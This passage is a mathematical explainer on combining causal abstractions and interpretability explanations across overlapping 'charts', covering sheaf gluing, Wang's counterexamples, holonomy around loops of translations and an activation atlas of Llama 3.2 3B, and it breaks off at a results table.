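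In *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025) arrange collections of causal models in this order, from fine to coarse. One example is a set of research teams that use different atlases to divide the brain into regions. The framework also has maps from coarse to fine, called embeddings, which pick a detailed state to stand for each coarse one. Embedding a coarse state and then abstracting it must return the original, but abstracting a detailed state and then embedding the result loses detail. For example, abstracting the pair (3, 1) to its sum, 4, and then embedding 4 as two equal halves gives (2, 2).

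The weakest useful grade is a shared coarsening that still makes some distinctions. Let map 4 have the cells {1, 2}, {3, 5} and {4, 6}. Maps 1 and 4 don't translate into each other, but both translate into map 2. Users of maps 1 and 4 could therefore compare only whether a state is in {1, 2}.

In *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025) make this grade the condition for communication. Two subjects, which may be AI agents or just sensors, have a link if their causal models share an interventionally consistent abstraction. Subjects without a direct link can still exchange knowledge through others, but each perspective along the path filters it. In terms of cells, a distinction gets through only if every shared coarsening along the path preserves it. The framework is mathematical and doesn't establish how much AI systems and people share.

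### Observed states and forced ones

Among patients who are neither sedated nor on a ventilator, the heartbeat and the EEG always match, so maps A and B agree on every observed patient. They disagree if we force the heartbeat to 0 in a patient with brain function, the same intervention that already made map A fail. Map A then returns "dead", while map B still returns "alive". If we instead force the heartbeat to 1 in a patient without brain function, map A returns "alive" and map B returns "dead". The translation that sends "alive" to "alive" is wrong in both cases.

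The heartbeat and the EEG match in undisturbed patients because both are effects of brain function. Intervening to set one cuts its connection to that common cause. Agreement under interventions is therefore the fibre condition applied to a larger set of states that includes those produced by interventions. It implies agreement on observed states, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Chart A is valid only if it excludes "force $h$", so this intervention is not part of the overlap. We can't learn this from records of undisturbed patients, since they would show perfect agreement whether or not the exclusion was necessary. An interchange intervention would reveal it, because copying the heartbeat from a run on a dead patient into a run on a living one is the same as forcing the heartbeat to 0.

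*Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) measures an abstraction's error separately for each intervention and takes the largest as the overall error. The abstraction counts as consistent only if its error is zero for all of them, so a perfect match on undisturbed data meets the requirement only for the case with no intervention.

Once two charts do hold on their overlap, the translation respects the shared interventions automatically. If both charts permit $I$, closure keeps $I(s)$ inside both regions. Writing $v = \tau_1(s)$, we get

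$$t_{12}\big(\omega_1(I)(v)\big) = t_{12}\big(\tau_1(I(s))\big) = \tau_2\big(I(s)\big) = \omega_2(I)\big(t_{12}(v)\big).$$

Intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. This follows from just the definition of a chart and the existence of $t_{12}$.

A similar argument covers the common refinement and the common coarsening. If two states share a cell of map 1, each shared intervention sends them to states that also share a cell of map 1, and the same holds for map 2. Each shared intervention therefore sends every cell of the refinement into a single cell of the refinement, and likewise for the coarsening, so both divisions give well-defined predictions about the shared interventions. They may still be useless as human concepts, because the argument doesn't ensure that a cell corresponds to anything people have a word for.

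Charts can also appear to share an intervention when they don't. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) discuss the intervention "set total cholesterol". Diets that produce the same total can have different effects because they produce different amounts of its two components, LDL and HDL. Rischel and Weichwald require the modeller to specify a probability distribution over the detailed interventions that could carry out the coarse one. If researchers tested one chart with one set of diets and a second chart with another, using the same name for both interventions would hide the difference. Only the diets that both charts permit belong to the overlap.

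### When one side can guarantee a translation

The fibre condition requires access to both maps. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure of a translation without knowing the other agent's concepts. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains these variables using a *latent*, a variable that nobody observes directly, and the two latents may be completely different.

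Each latent has to *mediate* between the observables, meaning that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given its value. For example, the unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is also *redundant*, meaning that one can work it out from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. They call a latent with both properties a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, because any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine it, and distant chunks are independent given its value.

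Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each mediates trivially. It is sufficient because everything the two observables share has to pass through Bob's latent, and a redundant variable is part of what they share. If both agents use natural latents, they can translate in both directions.

In the patient example, $X_1$ is the heartbeat and $X_2$ is the EEG. For patients with neither sedation nor a ventilator, brain function is a natural latent, since either monitor reveals it. Over all eight rows of the patient table, there is no exact natural latent. A redundant variable would have to be a function of the heartbeat alone and also of the EEG alone. It would take the same value for "no heartbeat, silent EEG" and "heartbeat, silent EEG", which share an EEG, and for "heartbeat, silent EEG" and "heartbeat, active EEG", which share a heartbeat. It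 would therefore be constant, and a constant can't explain why an active EEG never occurs without a heartbeat. So the guarantee applies on the overlap of charts A and B but not on the whole table.

Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate, and they extend the theorem to that case. Instead of an exact function, they require low *conditional entropy* $H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B)$, the average uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once Bob's is known. This entropy is zero exactly when the fibre condition holds, apart from cases of probability zero.

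One example is a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias almost determines the median of a batch, except when the coin is close to fair. The median shows only which side came up more often, so it can't be translated back into the bias.

The theorem assumes that the agents already agree on the observables and how to divide them up. It also covers only predictions under undisturbed conditions, so its guarantee doesn't extend to cases where the heartbeat is forced.

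### Three charts at once

Suppose that three charts share some states. We can translate from chart 1 to chart 3 directly or by way of chart 2, and for a consistent atlas the results must match:

$$t_{23}\big(t_{12}(v)\big) = t_{13}(v)$$

for every value $v$ that chart 1 takes on the triple overlap. Geometers call this the cocycle condition.

The condition $t_{23} \circ t_{12} = t_{13}$ holds automatically if all three translations come from maps on the same fine states. If a state $s$ in the triple overlap has $\tau_1(s) = v$, then $t_{12}(v) = \tau_2(s)$. Applying $t_{23}$ gives $\tau_3(s)$, which equals $t_{13}(v)$. Exact maps defined on the activations of a single network therefore always satisfy the condition.

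The proof covers only the states that all three charts share. In the six-state example, suppose that the region of chart 2 leaves out state 3, while charts 1 and 3 cover all six states. Map 1 now translates into map 2, and map 2 into map 3. The combined translation sends b to q and then to y, which is correct for state 4. But state 3 also has the value b, and map 3 labels it x. No direct translation from map 1 to map 3 exists on their full overlap, and the detour conceals this. A user who knows only the value b can't tell whether the detour is safe. (Charts can also form a loop in which no three share a state, and then the condition has nothing to test.)

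Approximate translations can violate the condition even on shared states. Suppose that three charts label the same eight patients for the same yes-or-no concept.

| Patients | Chart 1 | Chart 2 | Chart 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No exact translation exists, so we translate each value into the one it most often occurs with in the other chart. From chart 1 to chart 2, the value 1 becomes 1, which is right for two patients out of three. From chart 2 to chart 3, 1 also becomes 1, which is right for three out of four. But the best direct translation from chart 1 to chart 3 turns 1 into 0, because two of the three patients with a 1 in chart 1 have a 0 in chart 3.

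The risk is greater if the translations come from different data, since each may be accurate only for the cases in its own data. It also arises if the maps aren't defined on the same underlying states. D'Acunto and colleagues study this setting, with agents that share neither a global causal model nor joint observations. The proof above then has no common state to start from, so agreement among three agents has to be established separately.

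### How errors add up along a chain

Exact abstractions can be chained because, as Geiger and colleagues note, the composition of two exact transformations is also exact wherever it is defined. Partial maps can be composed only where the first map's output falls within the second map's domain.

When translations are approximate, a two-step translation can be wrong about a patient only if at least one of its steps is wrong about that patient, so its error rate is at most the sum of the two steps' error rates. In the table above, the step from chart 1 to chart 2 is wrong for three of the eight patients, and the step from chart 2 to chart 3 is wrong for one. The combined translation is wrong for four, the most the bound allows, while the best direct translation is wrong for three. The bound requires both error rates to come from the same patients, because a second step measured on other patients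 could be wrong much more often on these eight.

Probabilistic models need more care, because some common measures of error don't add up in this way. Rischel and Weichwald show this with a model of two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room. They simplify it twice, first removing the influence of one air conditioner and then that of the other. They calculate the errors using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With both machines at their highest setting, the first simplification has an error of 0.22 and the second 0.39, but the two together have an error of 1.52. The temperature is above its lowest value in 39% of cases in the original model, but almost never in the final one. Rischel and Weichwald also prove that two steps with arbitrarily small errors can have an arbitrarily large combined error.

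They replace this measure with the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. Imagine that a fair coin decides which of two distributions we draw a sample from. The distance is the square root of the information, in bits, that the sample gives about the coin, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that a single sample always tells apart. The error of an abstraction $f$ is the largest such distance over all interventions on the coarse model, and for two abstractions in a row,

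$$\mathrm{error}(\text{both steps}) \le \mathrm{error}(f) + \mathrm{error}(g).$$

For the air conditioners, the two steps now have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and together they have an error of 0.37, below the limit of 0.42.

The proof relies on two properties of the distance. It obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and it never grows when both distributions pass through the same further step. A measure based on distances between outcomes can lack the second property. If chart 1 places two values one unit apart and chart 2 places them two units apart, relabelling alone doubles the error. Rischel and Weichwald note that allowing only maps that never increase distances avoids this.

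The bound is useful for short chains but soon becomes loose. For ten steps with an error of 0.05 each, it is 0.5, half the maximum, though the actual error may be much smaller. The bound also applies only to chains in which every model is an abstraction of the one before. A route from one chart to another through a shared coarsening is not such a chain, because the second step has to supply detail that the coarsening discarded.

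## When maps that agree on overlaps combine into one

If two charts agree on their overlap, their maps can always be combined into a single map on the union of their regions. Combining the charts is harder if each comes with its own coarse model, because whether it is possible then depends on when two explanations count as the same.

### Functions into one set of values

A *presheaf* assigns a set of possible data to each region and gives a way to restrict data from a region to any smaller region inside it. Restricting in two steps must give the same result as restricting in one. For abstraction maps, the data on a region are the functions from its states to concept values, and restricting a function means dropping its values outside the smaller region.

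Suppose that several regions cover a larger one. A presheaf may have either, both or neither of these properties:

- *Separation*: if two items of data on the large region have the same restriction to each of the smaller ones, they are the same item.
- *Gluing*: if we choose one item on each smaller region, and the choices agree on all overlaps, then some item on the large region restricts to all of them.

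A presheaf with both properties is a *sheaf*. In a sheaf, data chosen for every region combine into exactly one item on the whole, called a *global section*, if they agree on all overlaps. *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (2026) uses the same condition, but works with a finite set of contexts rather than a full sheaf.

Functions into one fixed set of values form a sheaf. Take regions $U_1, \dots, U_n$ with maps $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ that agree on every overlap, and define

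$$\tau(s) = \tau_i(s) \quad\text{for any } i \text{ with } s \in U_i.$$

If a state $s$ lies in several regions, their maps $\tau_i$ agree on it, so we can use any of them. The combined map is the only one on the union that matches every $\tau_i$, since every state there lies in some region whose map already gives it a value. We only need to check that the maps agree in pairs, however many there are.

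For the patient, the combined map reads the heartbeat if there is no ventilator and the EEG if there is no sedation:

$$\tau(s) = \begin{cases} h(s) & \text{if } m = 0\\ e(s) & \text{if } k = 0\end{cases}$$

With neither ventilator nor sedation, both lines apply and give the same answer. The combined map is right about all six states in the two regions, but it has no value for the two states with $k = m = 1$. Each could be "alive" or "dead", so there are four ways to extend the map to the whole table, and all four agree with maps A and B. Only one is correct, and the two charts don't determine which.

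To be a chart, the combined map also needs a list of permitted interventions. The list can include setting $c$, stopping sedation and switching off a ventilator, but it can't allow starting either treatment everywhere, because the union of the two regions isn't closed under those interventions.

Gluing can fail if we put a requirement on the whole map. Suppose we accept only maps that read a single monitor. Map A reads only the heartbeat and map B only the EEG, and no single-monitor map matches both A and B on the six states. *On the Sheafification of Higher-Order Message Passing* (2025) mentions a standard example of the same problem: continuous functions on the real line form a sheaf, but bounded ones don't. The function $f(x) = x$ is bounded on every finite interval but not on the whole line. A general repair called *sheafification* turns any presheaf into a sheaf. For the one-monitor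 maps, it would admit maps that read one monitor in one region and the other elsewhere, as the atlas does.

Probability distributions have neither property. *State-independent all-versus-nothing arguments* (Kim and Abramsky, 2023) explains this in a review of contextuality, a topic in the foundations of quantum physics and one source of the methods used here. Separation fails because the statistics of each coin alone can't distinguish two fair coins that always match from two that never match.

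### Explanations that bring their own coarse model

So far, we have fixed the concept values in advance. In practice, interpretability researchers explain each region with its own coarse model, and those who study different regions may build their models differently. Two models may make the same predictions but have different internal states, so we have to decide which differences matter before we can check whether the explanations agree on an overlap.

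Wang (2026), in *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems*, treats this problem directly. The preprint represents the system under study as a *Mealy machine*, a device that is always in some state, takes an input, gives an output and moves to a next state. A vending machine is a simple case, with the money inserted so far as its state. In symbols, the machine is a function

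$$\alpha : S \times I \to S \times O,$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $I$ the inputs and $O$ the outputs. For a neural network, Wang suggests taking the hidden activations at a layer as the states, with $\alpha$ computing the next layer's activations and the network's output.

A *judge* defines what counts as interpretable through two functions, $j_I : I \to I'$ and $j_O : O \to O'$, which summarise raw inputs and outputs in human terms. An explanation is then a second Mealy machine $\alpha'$, with inputs in $I'$ and outputs in $O'$, together with a way of reading the original machine's states as states of $\alpha'$. Explanations under the same judge must use the same summaries, but their internal states can be chosen freely. In the terms used for charts, $\alpha'$ is the coarse model, and the state readings and summaries together serve as the abstraction map.

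Wang gives each state two readings, $\psi_b$ for when it is the state before a step and $\psi_a$ for when it is the state after one. The reason is that a region may contain states from which the system can leave the region, so the states before a step and the states after it may form different sets. If the system goes from $s$ to $s^+$ on input $i$ and gives output $o$, the explanation must satisfy

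$$\alpha'\big(\psi_b(s),\, j_I(i)\big) = \big(\psi_a(s^+),\, j_O(o)\big).$$

This has the form of interventional consistency, with inputs in place of interventions. The two readings of a state may differ even if the region is closed, so that the states before and after a step form the same set. Wang's counterexamples depend on the readings being allowed to differ.

A region consists of some of the system's states, inputs and outputs. A set of regions is a covering only if every combination of state and input occurs in at least one region. The preprint requires the sets involved to meet a technical condition, which finite sets and the usual activation functions of neural networks satisfy. It uses the language of category theory, but its main proofs are direct arguments about states and sets.

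### Four notions of "the same explanation"

Wang compares four rules for when two explanations of a region count as equal.

| Rule | Two explanations are equal if | Separation | Gluing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | they are identical, including their internal states | Yes | Yes |
| Cogerm | both work through a common inner machine | No | Yes |
| Behavioural | they predict the same outputs for every sequence of summarised inputs | Yes | No |
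| Restricted-interface | they predict the same outputs for every sequence of summarised inputs that occur in the region | For some coverings | No |

The raw rule gives a sheaf because it reduces the problem to the easy case. Two raw explanations that agree on an overlap already use the same machine, so only their readings need to be glued, and these are functions into a fixed set of states. But the rule is too strict to be useful, because two researchers who found the same mechanism but named its states differently would count as disagreeing.

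The cogerm rule treats two explanations as equal if some machine fits inside both of their machines and both readings pass through it, so names and unused spare states don't matter. The rule still detects differences in structure that don't affect predictions. *Presheaves of Explanations on Categories of Systems* (Wang, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop talk, compares a machine that cycles through three states with one that cycles through six. Both give the same output forever, so they make the same predictions, but no machine fits inside both, because the six-state cycle has no smaller machine inside it and doesn't fit inside the three-state cycle.

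A small example shows why separation fails for this rule. Let $x$ and $y$ be two states such that once the system is in either one, it stays there and always outputs 0. One explanation maps both to a single state, and another maps them to two different states. On $x$ alone or $y$ alone, each explanation uses one state that outputs 0 forever, so the explanations are equal on each state separately but differ on the two together.

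The table's "yes" for gluing is right for two regions but wrong for three in a ring. Suppose we add a third state $z$ that behaves like the others, and take the regions $\{x, y\}$, $\{y, z\}$ and $\{z, x\}$. The first explanation merges $x$ with $y$, the second merges $y$ with $z$, and the third keeps $z$ and $x$ apart. Any two regions share just one state, and the explanations agree about it. But no combined explanation can merge $x$ with $y$ and $y$ with $z$ while keeping $z$ apart from $x$. Wang's proof joins the machines one after another and assumes that each join leaves the pieces intact, but in the ring the last join forces the third machine's two states together.

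Wang prefers the behavioural rule for interpretability because an explanation's predictions matter more there than how it is wired. Separation is easy to prove for this rule. Two explanations are equal on a region if they make the same predictions from each of its states. Every state of the whole region lies in at least one of the pieces, so explanations that are equal on all the pieces are equal on the whole. However, according to the table, this rule does not satisfy gluing.

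### The four-state counterexample

Wang's example of a gluing failure has four states and two inputs, $a$ and $b$. The output depends only on the current state.

| State | Output | Next state on $a$ | Next state on $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 0 | $s_0$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_1$ | 1 | $s_1$ | $s_1$ |
| $s_2$ | 1 | $s_1$ | $s_1$ |
| $s_3$ | 1 | $s_3$ | $s_2$ |

The judge leaves the outputs unchanged but summarises both inputs by the same symbol, so an explanation can't distinguish $a$ from $b$. The first region is $\{s_0, s_1, s_2\}$ and the second is $\{s_1, s_2, s_3\}$.

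On the second region every output is 1, so a one-state machine that always outputs 1 explains it. For the first region, Wang uses a two-state machine in which $p_0$ outputs 0 forever and $p_1$ outputs 1 forever. Before a step, $s_0$ corresponds to $p_0$, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ correspond to $p_1$. After a step, $s_0$ and $s_2$ correspond to $p_0$, and $s_1$ corresponds to $p_1$. The equation for explanations holds for every state and input in the region.

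The two explanations agree on the overlap $\{s_1, s_2\}$, since both predict 1 forever from either state. But they don't combine:

1. Suppose that a combined explanation exists. From $s_0$, input $a$ leads to $s_0$ and input $b$ leads to $s_2$. The explanation sees the same input in both cases and can make only one move, so $s_0$ and $s_2$ have the same reading after a step.
2. From $s_3$, the two inputs lead to $s_3$ and $s_2$, so these also have the same reading after a step. Call the shared reading of all three states $p$.
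3. On the first region, the combined explanation must make the same predictions as the local one, which predicts 0 forever from $s_0$. Its first step leads to $p$, so it also predicts 0 forever from $p$.
4. On the second region, it must predict 1 forever from $s_3$. Its first step again leads to $p$, so it predicts 1 forever from $p$, which contradicts step 3.

The problem comes from $s_2$, which corresponds to $p_1$ before a step and to $p_0$ after one in the first region's explanation. The comparison on the overlap covers only the "before" reading, because no step that starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ ends in $s_2$.

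The local explanation satisfies the equation at every single step but can still get a sequence of two steps wrong. If the system starts in $s_0$ and receives $b$ twice, it outputs 0, moves to $s_2$ and then outputs 1. The explanation starts in $p_0$ and predicts 0 both times. The second prediction is wrong because the reading of $s_2$ changes between the end of the first step and the start of the second.

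If each state must have one reading, whether it comes before or after a step, then the first region has no explanation. In that region, $s_0$ and $s_2$ must again have the same reading, since the explanation can't distinguish the two inputs. But the system outputs 0 in $s_0$ and 1 in $s_2$, and a machine can't give two different outputs from the same state on the same input. The example therefore no longer shows a failure of gluing, because the first region has no explanation to glue.

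### Explanations with one reading per state

The charts defined earlier have one reading per state, because $\tau$ is a function of the state alone, and their regions are closed. If Wang's explanations meet the same conditions, the behavioural rule does allow gluing, at least in the finite case. This argument isn't in Wang's preprint. We assume that the regions differ only in their states and that no input leads out of any of them. Each local explanation assigns each state a complete set of predictions, one for every sequence of summarised inputs. These assignments are functions into the same fixed set, so explanations that agree on overlaps determine one function on the union. We build the combined machine by placing the local machines side by side and merging states with the same predictions. The successors of such states under each input also have the same predictions, so the merged machine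 is well defined. Every step of the system lies inside some region, so the equation holds everywhere.

The merged machine may be much larger than a researcher hoped. Wang (2026) describes a toy sentiment classifier in the seminar slides *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability*. The classifier keeps a score from 0 to 3. A positive word raises the score by one and a negative word lowers it by one, up to the limits, and the output is "negative" for 0 and 1 and "positive" for 2 and 3. Wang gives a two-state explanation for scores 0 to 2 and another for scores 1 to 3, and treats the lack of an equally simple explanation of the whole as a gluing failure. The full classifier, with its outputs translated, is still an explanation of itself. Gluing loses the small size, much as it lost boundedness on the real line. The two-state explanations also need double readings. With one reading per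 state, each region needs three states and the whole needs four.

The counterexample to separation also relies on double readings. It concerns the restricted-interface rule and splits the system by input instead of by state. Suppose a system has two states, $s_1$ with output 0 and $s_2$ with output 1. Input $a$ always leads to $s_1$, and input $b$ always leads to $s_2$. The judge changes nothing. One region allows only input $a$ and the other only input $b$, and together they cover every combination of state and input.

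The system itself is one explanation. A second explanation makes the same predictions when the inputs are all $a$ or all $b$, but from $s_1$ it predicts 0 and then 1 for the sequence $a, b$, while the system outputs 0 twice. It can do this because the reading of $s_1$ after a step responds to $b$ differently from the reading of $s_1$ before a step. The rule compares only sequences of $a$ on the first region and only sequences of $b$ on the second, so the two explanations count as equal on both. They differ on the combined region, where mixed sequences occur, so separation fails.

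The behavioural rule detects the difference on either region, because it compares predictions for all summarised inputs, including those that never occur in that region. For the same reason, the restricted-interface rule causes no problem if every region contains all the summarised inputs. If each state has only one reading, the second explanation is not allowed. Any explanation of the whole must then predict the system's actual outputs for every sequence of inputs, so no two explanations can differ.

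A researcher might make the same mistake with a language model by testing an explanation on English prompts and French prompts but never on a prompt that switches language halfway. An explanation that passes both tests could still be wrong about the mixed prompt, depending on whether its interpretation of the model's internal state has to stay the same from one step to the next.

Wang warns beside the table in the workshop slides that the results are delicate: "Finicky, tweaking the definitions gives different results!" The slides also note that the final versions might differ, and one result already does. The slides list separation for the restricted-interface rule as a plain "no", while the preprint keeps it for some coverings. The preprint is labelled a draft and is listed in ACT 2026's *Accepted papers and talks* (2026), for a conference on applied category theory. The seminar slides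 leave open how often such failures happen in real models. The table is therefore a guide to which definitions need care, and its "no" for behavioural gluing shouldn't be cited as evidence that explanations of neural networks don't fit together.

### Explanations without internal states

There is one kind of gluing failure that doesn't depend on double readings. A *stateless* explanation has a single internal state, so there is nothing to read in two ways. It is just a function $g$ from summarised inputs to summarised outputs. If $f$ is the function that the system computes, the equation becomes

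$$g\big(j_I(i)\big) = j_O\big(f(i)\big) \quad\text{for every input } i \text{ in the region}.$$

Wang counts a probe, which predicts a concept score from a summary of the input, as a stateless explanation. Under the restricted-interface rule, $g$ only needs values for summaries that occur in the region, and the equation determines all of them. A region therefore has at most one stateless explanation. By the fibre condition, $g$ exists exactly when all inputs with the same summary lead to the same summarised output.

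The patient example shows how gluing can fail. The input is the patient's condition $(c, k, m)$, the output is recovery, and the judge summarises the condition by two monitors, heartbeat and EEG. Each region has an explanation. Recovery follows the heartbeat when there is no ventilator, and it follows the EEG when there is no sedation. The two explanations agree where the regions overlap.

There is no explanation on the union, because a heartbeat with a silent EEG is consistent with both a sedated patient who recovers and a ventilated patient who doesn't.

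Maps A and B did combine on these same six states, because the combined map included whether there was a ventilator, and that determined which of the two maps applied. The judge here has removed that information. Local explanations in human terms can all be correct and agree wherever their regions overlap, and a user can still be unable to tell from those terms alone which one to use.

The behavioural rule would have revealed the conflict earlier, because it compares the two explanations on all monitor readings, including a heartbeat with a silent EEG, which never occurs in the overlap. The first explanation predicts recovery for this reading and the second predicts no recovery, so they don't agree under this rule. This suggests that anyone with two local explanations can easily check for conflicts by comparing their predictions for every summary that occurs in both regions, even if no input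 in the overlap produces it.

Wang's main positive result says when stateless explanations always combine under the restricted-interface rule. Here a *fibre of the judge* is the set of all inputs with the same summary. A fibre is *disconnected* if it splits into two separate pieces, and *robustly* disconnected if the split persists when we add all inputs with nearly the same summary. More exactly, for a summary $t$ there must be a small neighbourhood $N$ of $t$ and two open sets $V$ and $W$ that don't meet, such that each contains part of the fibre of $t$ and

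$$j_I^{-1}(N) \subseteq V \cup W.$$

According to the theorem, gluing holds exactly when no fibre of the judge is robustly disconnected. The theorem applies when all the functions are continuous, the regions are open, and the inputs form a compact set, such as a square with its edges included. The summarised outputs must also form a connected set with more than one point, such as the scores between 0 and 1.

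Connected fibres are enough because they guarantee that any two inputs with the same summary have the same output. If one region contains both inputs, its local explanation gives them the same output. If not, we can get from one to the other through overlapping regions without leaving the fibre, because it is connected, and the output stays the same all the way. If the fibre is in two pieces, each piece can lie in a different region, and their outputs need not match. For the converse, Wang constructs a system whose output is constant on one piece and rises smoothly to a different value on the other.

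The word "robustly" is needed because of examples such as a square with its centre removed. Suppose the judge keeps only the horizontal position of a point, so that each fibre is a vertical line. The hole splits the line through the centre into two pieces, but the lines just beside it are whole, so the output is constant along each of them. By continuity, the output must also be the same on the two pieces of the middle line. Gluing therefore still holds, because the middle fibre is disconnected but not robustly so.

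The theorem doesn't cover this example, though, because a square with a missing point isn't compact. If the inputs are compact, Wang's proof shows that every disconnected fibre is robustly disconnected. The fibre's two pieces are closed, so we can enclose them in disjoint open sets, and compactness ensures that the inputs with nearly the same summary also lie inside those sets. Under its stated assumptions, the theorem therefore simplifies to the claim that gluing holds exactly when every fibre of the judge is connected.

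A yes-or-no concept such as "alive" doesn't satisfy the assumption about outputs, because its two values aren't connected. Connected fibres still guarantee gluing, since that half of the theorem doesn't use the assumption, but the converse can fail. If the inputs form one connected piece, every continuous function from them to "alive" and "dead" is constant, so gluing holds whatever the fibres look like.

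Text prompts are separate points, so a fibre is disconnected whenever the judge gives two prompts the same summary, and there is no general guarantee. For a finite set of inputs and a particular set of regions, an elementary version of the argument still provides a test. Two inputs are linked if they have the same summary and some region contains both. If these links connect all the inputs within each fibre, stateless explanations combine for every system. If the links leave some fibre in two parts, the explanations fail to combine for a system that gives a different output on each part. In the patient example, the two patients with a heartbeat and a silent EEG belong to different regions and are not linked. Adding a region that contains both would expose the conflict, because that region would have no explanation in terms of the monitors.

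## Agreement pair by pair, disagreement around a loop

A collection of charts can fail to combine even when every pair translates perfectly. This can happen only when at least three charts form a ring and nobody has fixed the meaning of their labels in advance.

### A ring of three charts

Suppose part of an AI's world model has six states, and three charts each describe four of them. Each chart labels one end of an axis "better" and the other "worse".

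| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart 1 | better | worse | | | better | worse |
| Chart 2 | better | worse | better | worse | | |
| Chart 3 | | | better | worse | worse | better |

Charts 1 and 2 share states 1 and 2, charts 2 and 3 share states 3 and 4, and charts 3 and 1 share states 5 and 6. No state belongs to all three charts, so there is nowhere to test the triple-overlap condition. The translations from chart 1 to chart 2 and from chart 2 to chart 3 keep the labels, but the one from chart 3 to chart 1 reverses them. All three translations are exact and work in both directions.

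If we start with "better" in chart 1 and translate all the way round, it is still "better" in charts 2 and 3 but returns to chart 1 as "worse". The round trip is

$$h = t_{31}\circ t_{23}\circ t_{12},$$

and the net change $h$ is the *holonomy* of the loop. The loop closes if $h$ leaves every value unchanged. Here it swaps the two labels.

No single labelling of the six states matches all three charts, however we rename each chart's labels. Swapping the labels of one chart changes both translations that involve it, so the number of reversing translations changes by two or stays the same. That number starts at one, so it stays odd and never reaches zero.

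When an AI translates a preference from one chart to another, the result depends on the route. If it translates "pursue what is better" from chart 1 to chart 3 through chart 2, it prefers state 6 to state 5, but if it translates directly, it prefers state 5 to state 6.

### Why the labels have to be free

Now suppose that "better" has one fixed meaning, such as what a particular person would choose. State 5 is then "better" in chart 1 and "worse" in chart 3, so at least one chart is wrong. We can find this contradiction by comparing the two charts on their overlap, without going around the loop. Functions into one fixed set of values form a sheaf, so charts that agree on every pairwise overlap can be combined.

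A loop can therefore hide a disagreement only if the labels are fixed up to translation and no further. This is realistic when researchers find axes in unlabelled activations. *Principal component analysis*, for example, finds the directions in which data vary most, but the sign of each direction is arbitrary. Asking people about one or two states in each chart would fix the labels, and any remaining conflict would then show up on a particular overlap.

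*What a collective can hold in common* (Salahshour, 2026) studies the same problem in groups of individuals with private representations of the world. Alice, Bob and Chao each represent the direction of food as an arrow, and every translation between two of them turns the arrow by 180 degrees. A message sent from one to another and back returns unchanged, but a message that goes from Alice to Bob to Chao and back to Alice arrives reversed. The loop still preserves the line that the arrow lies on, because a half-turn maps that line to itself. Similarly, the ring of charts can consistently represent that states 5 and 6 differ in value, but not which is better.

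The general rule is that a group can hold in common exactly what every loop leaves unchanged. Grover and Bourgerie (2026), in *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?*, state it for translations that rotate a plane: the global sections correspond to the vectors at any one node that every loop returns unchanged. A single loop with any rotation at all leaves only the zero vector. (One can also find the global sections without listing loops, from a matrix called the Laplacian.)

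Salahshour also describes how renaming affects a loop. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the renamings in charts 1 and 2, the translation between them and the holonomy of a loop from chart 1 change as follows:

$$t_{12} \mapsto r_2\, t_{12}\, r_1^{-1}, \qquad h \mapsto r_1\, h\, r_1^{-1}.$$

All the renamings cancel except the one in the chart where the loop starts and ends. If the renamings are changes of axes, the rotation angles of $h$ stay the same, so they depend on the translations and not on the choice of names.

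Renaming can still make every translation trivial along a *spanning tree*, a set of links that connects all the charts without forming a loop. We start from one chart and rename the others one by one. With $N$ charts and $E$ links, this leaves $E - N + 1$ links, and the translation along each of these is now the holonomy of one loop. The ring has three charts and three links, so it has one such loop. If fair coin flips decided whether each translation keeps or reverses the labels, the ring would close with probability ½. Salahshour finds that, in general, independent random choices among $n$ possible translations close every loop with probability $n^{-(E-N+1)}$, so a large network of charts is very unlikely to be consistent by luck.

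### An atlas of a language model's activations

Javidnia looked for loops of this kind in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The data are about 200,000 activations from layer 16, each a list of 3,072 numbers, recorded while the model read encyclopedia articles, web pages and computer code. The method has seven steps.

1. Sort the activations into 128 clusters. Each cluster serves as a chart, with links to its nearest neighbours.
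2. In each chart, use the first 32 principal components as axes.
3. Take as the overlap of charts $u$ and $v$ all activations whose two nearest cluster centres are those of $u$ and $v$.
4. On the overlap, fit the linear map that best predicts coordinates in $v$ from coordinates in $u$. Then take the nearest map that preserves lengths and angles, and call it $Q$.
5. Build a second map from $u$ to $v$ of the same type, this time from the angles between the two sets of axes and without the overlap data. Call it $P$.
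6. Compute the edge defect $g = P^{\mathsf T} Q$, which applies $Q$ and then undoes $P$. It equals the identity $I$ if the two maps agree.
7. Multiply the edge defects around a loop to get $h$, and report the loop defect

$$D = \frac{\lVert h - I\rVert_F}{\sqrt{2k}}, \qquad k = 32,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Step 3 puts each activation in the overlap of just one pair of charts, so, as in the toy ring, no three charts share an activation.

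The largest connected part of this atlas has 90 charts and 173 links, which gives 84 loops. Javidnia repeated the analysis on two other models, with random axes in place of the principal components, and after removing links whose fitted map nearly flattens some direction.

| | Loops | Mean loop defect | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
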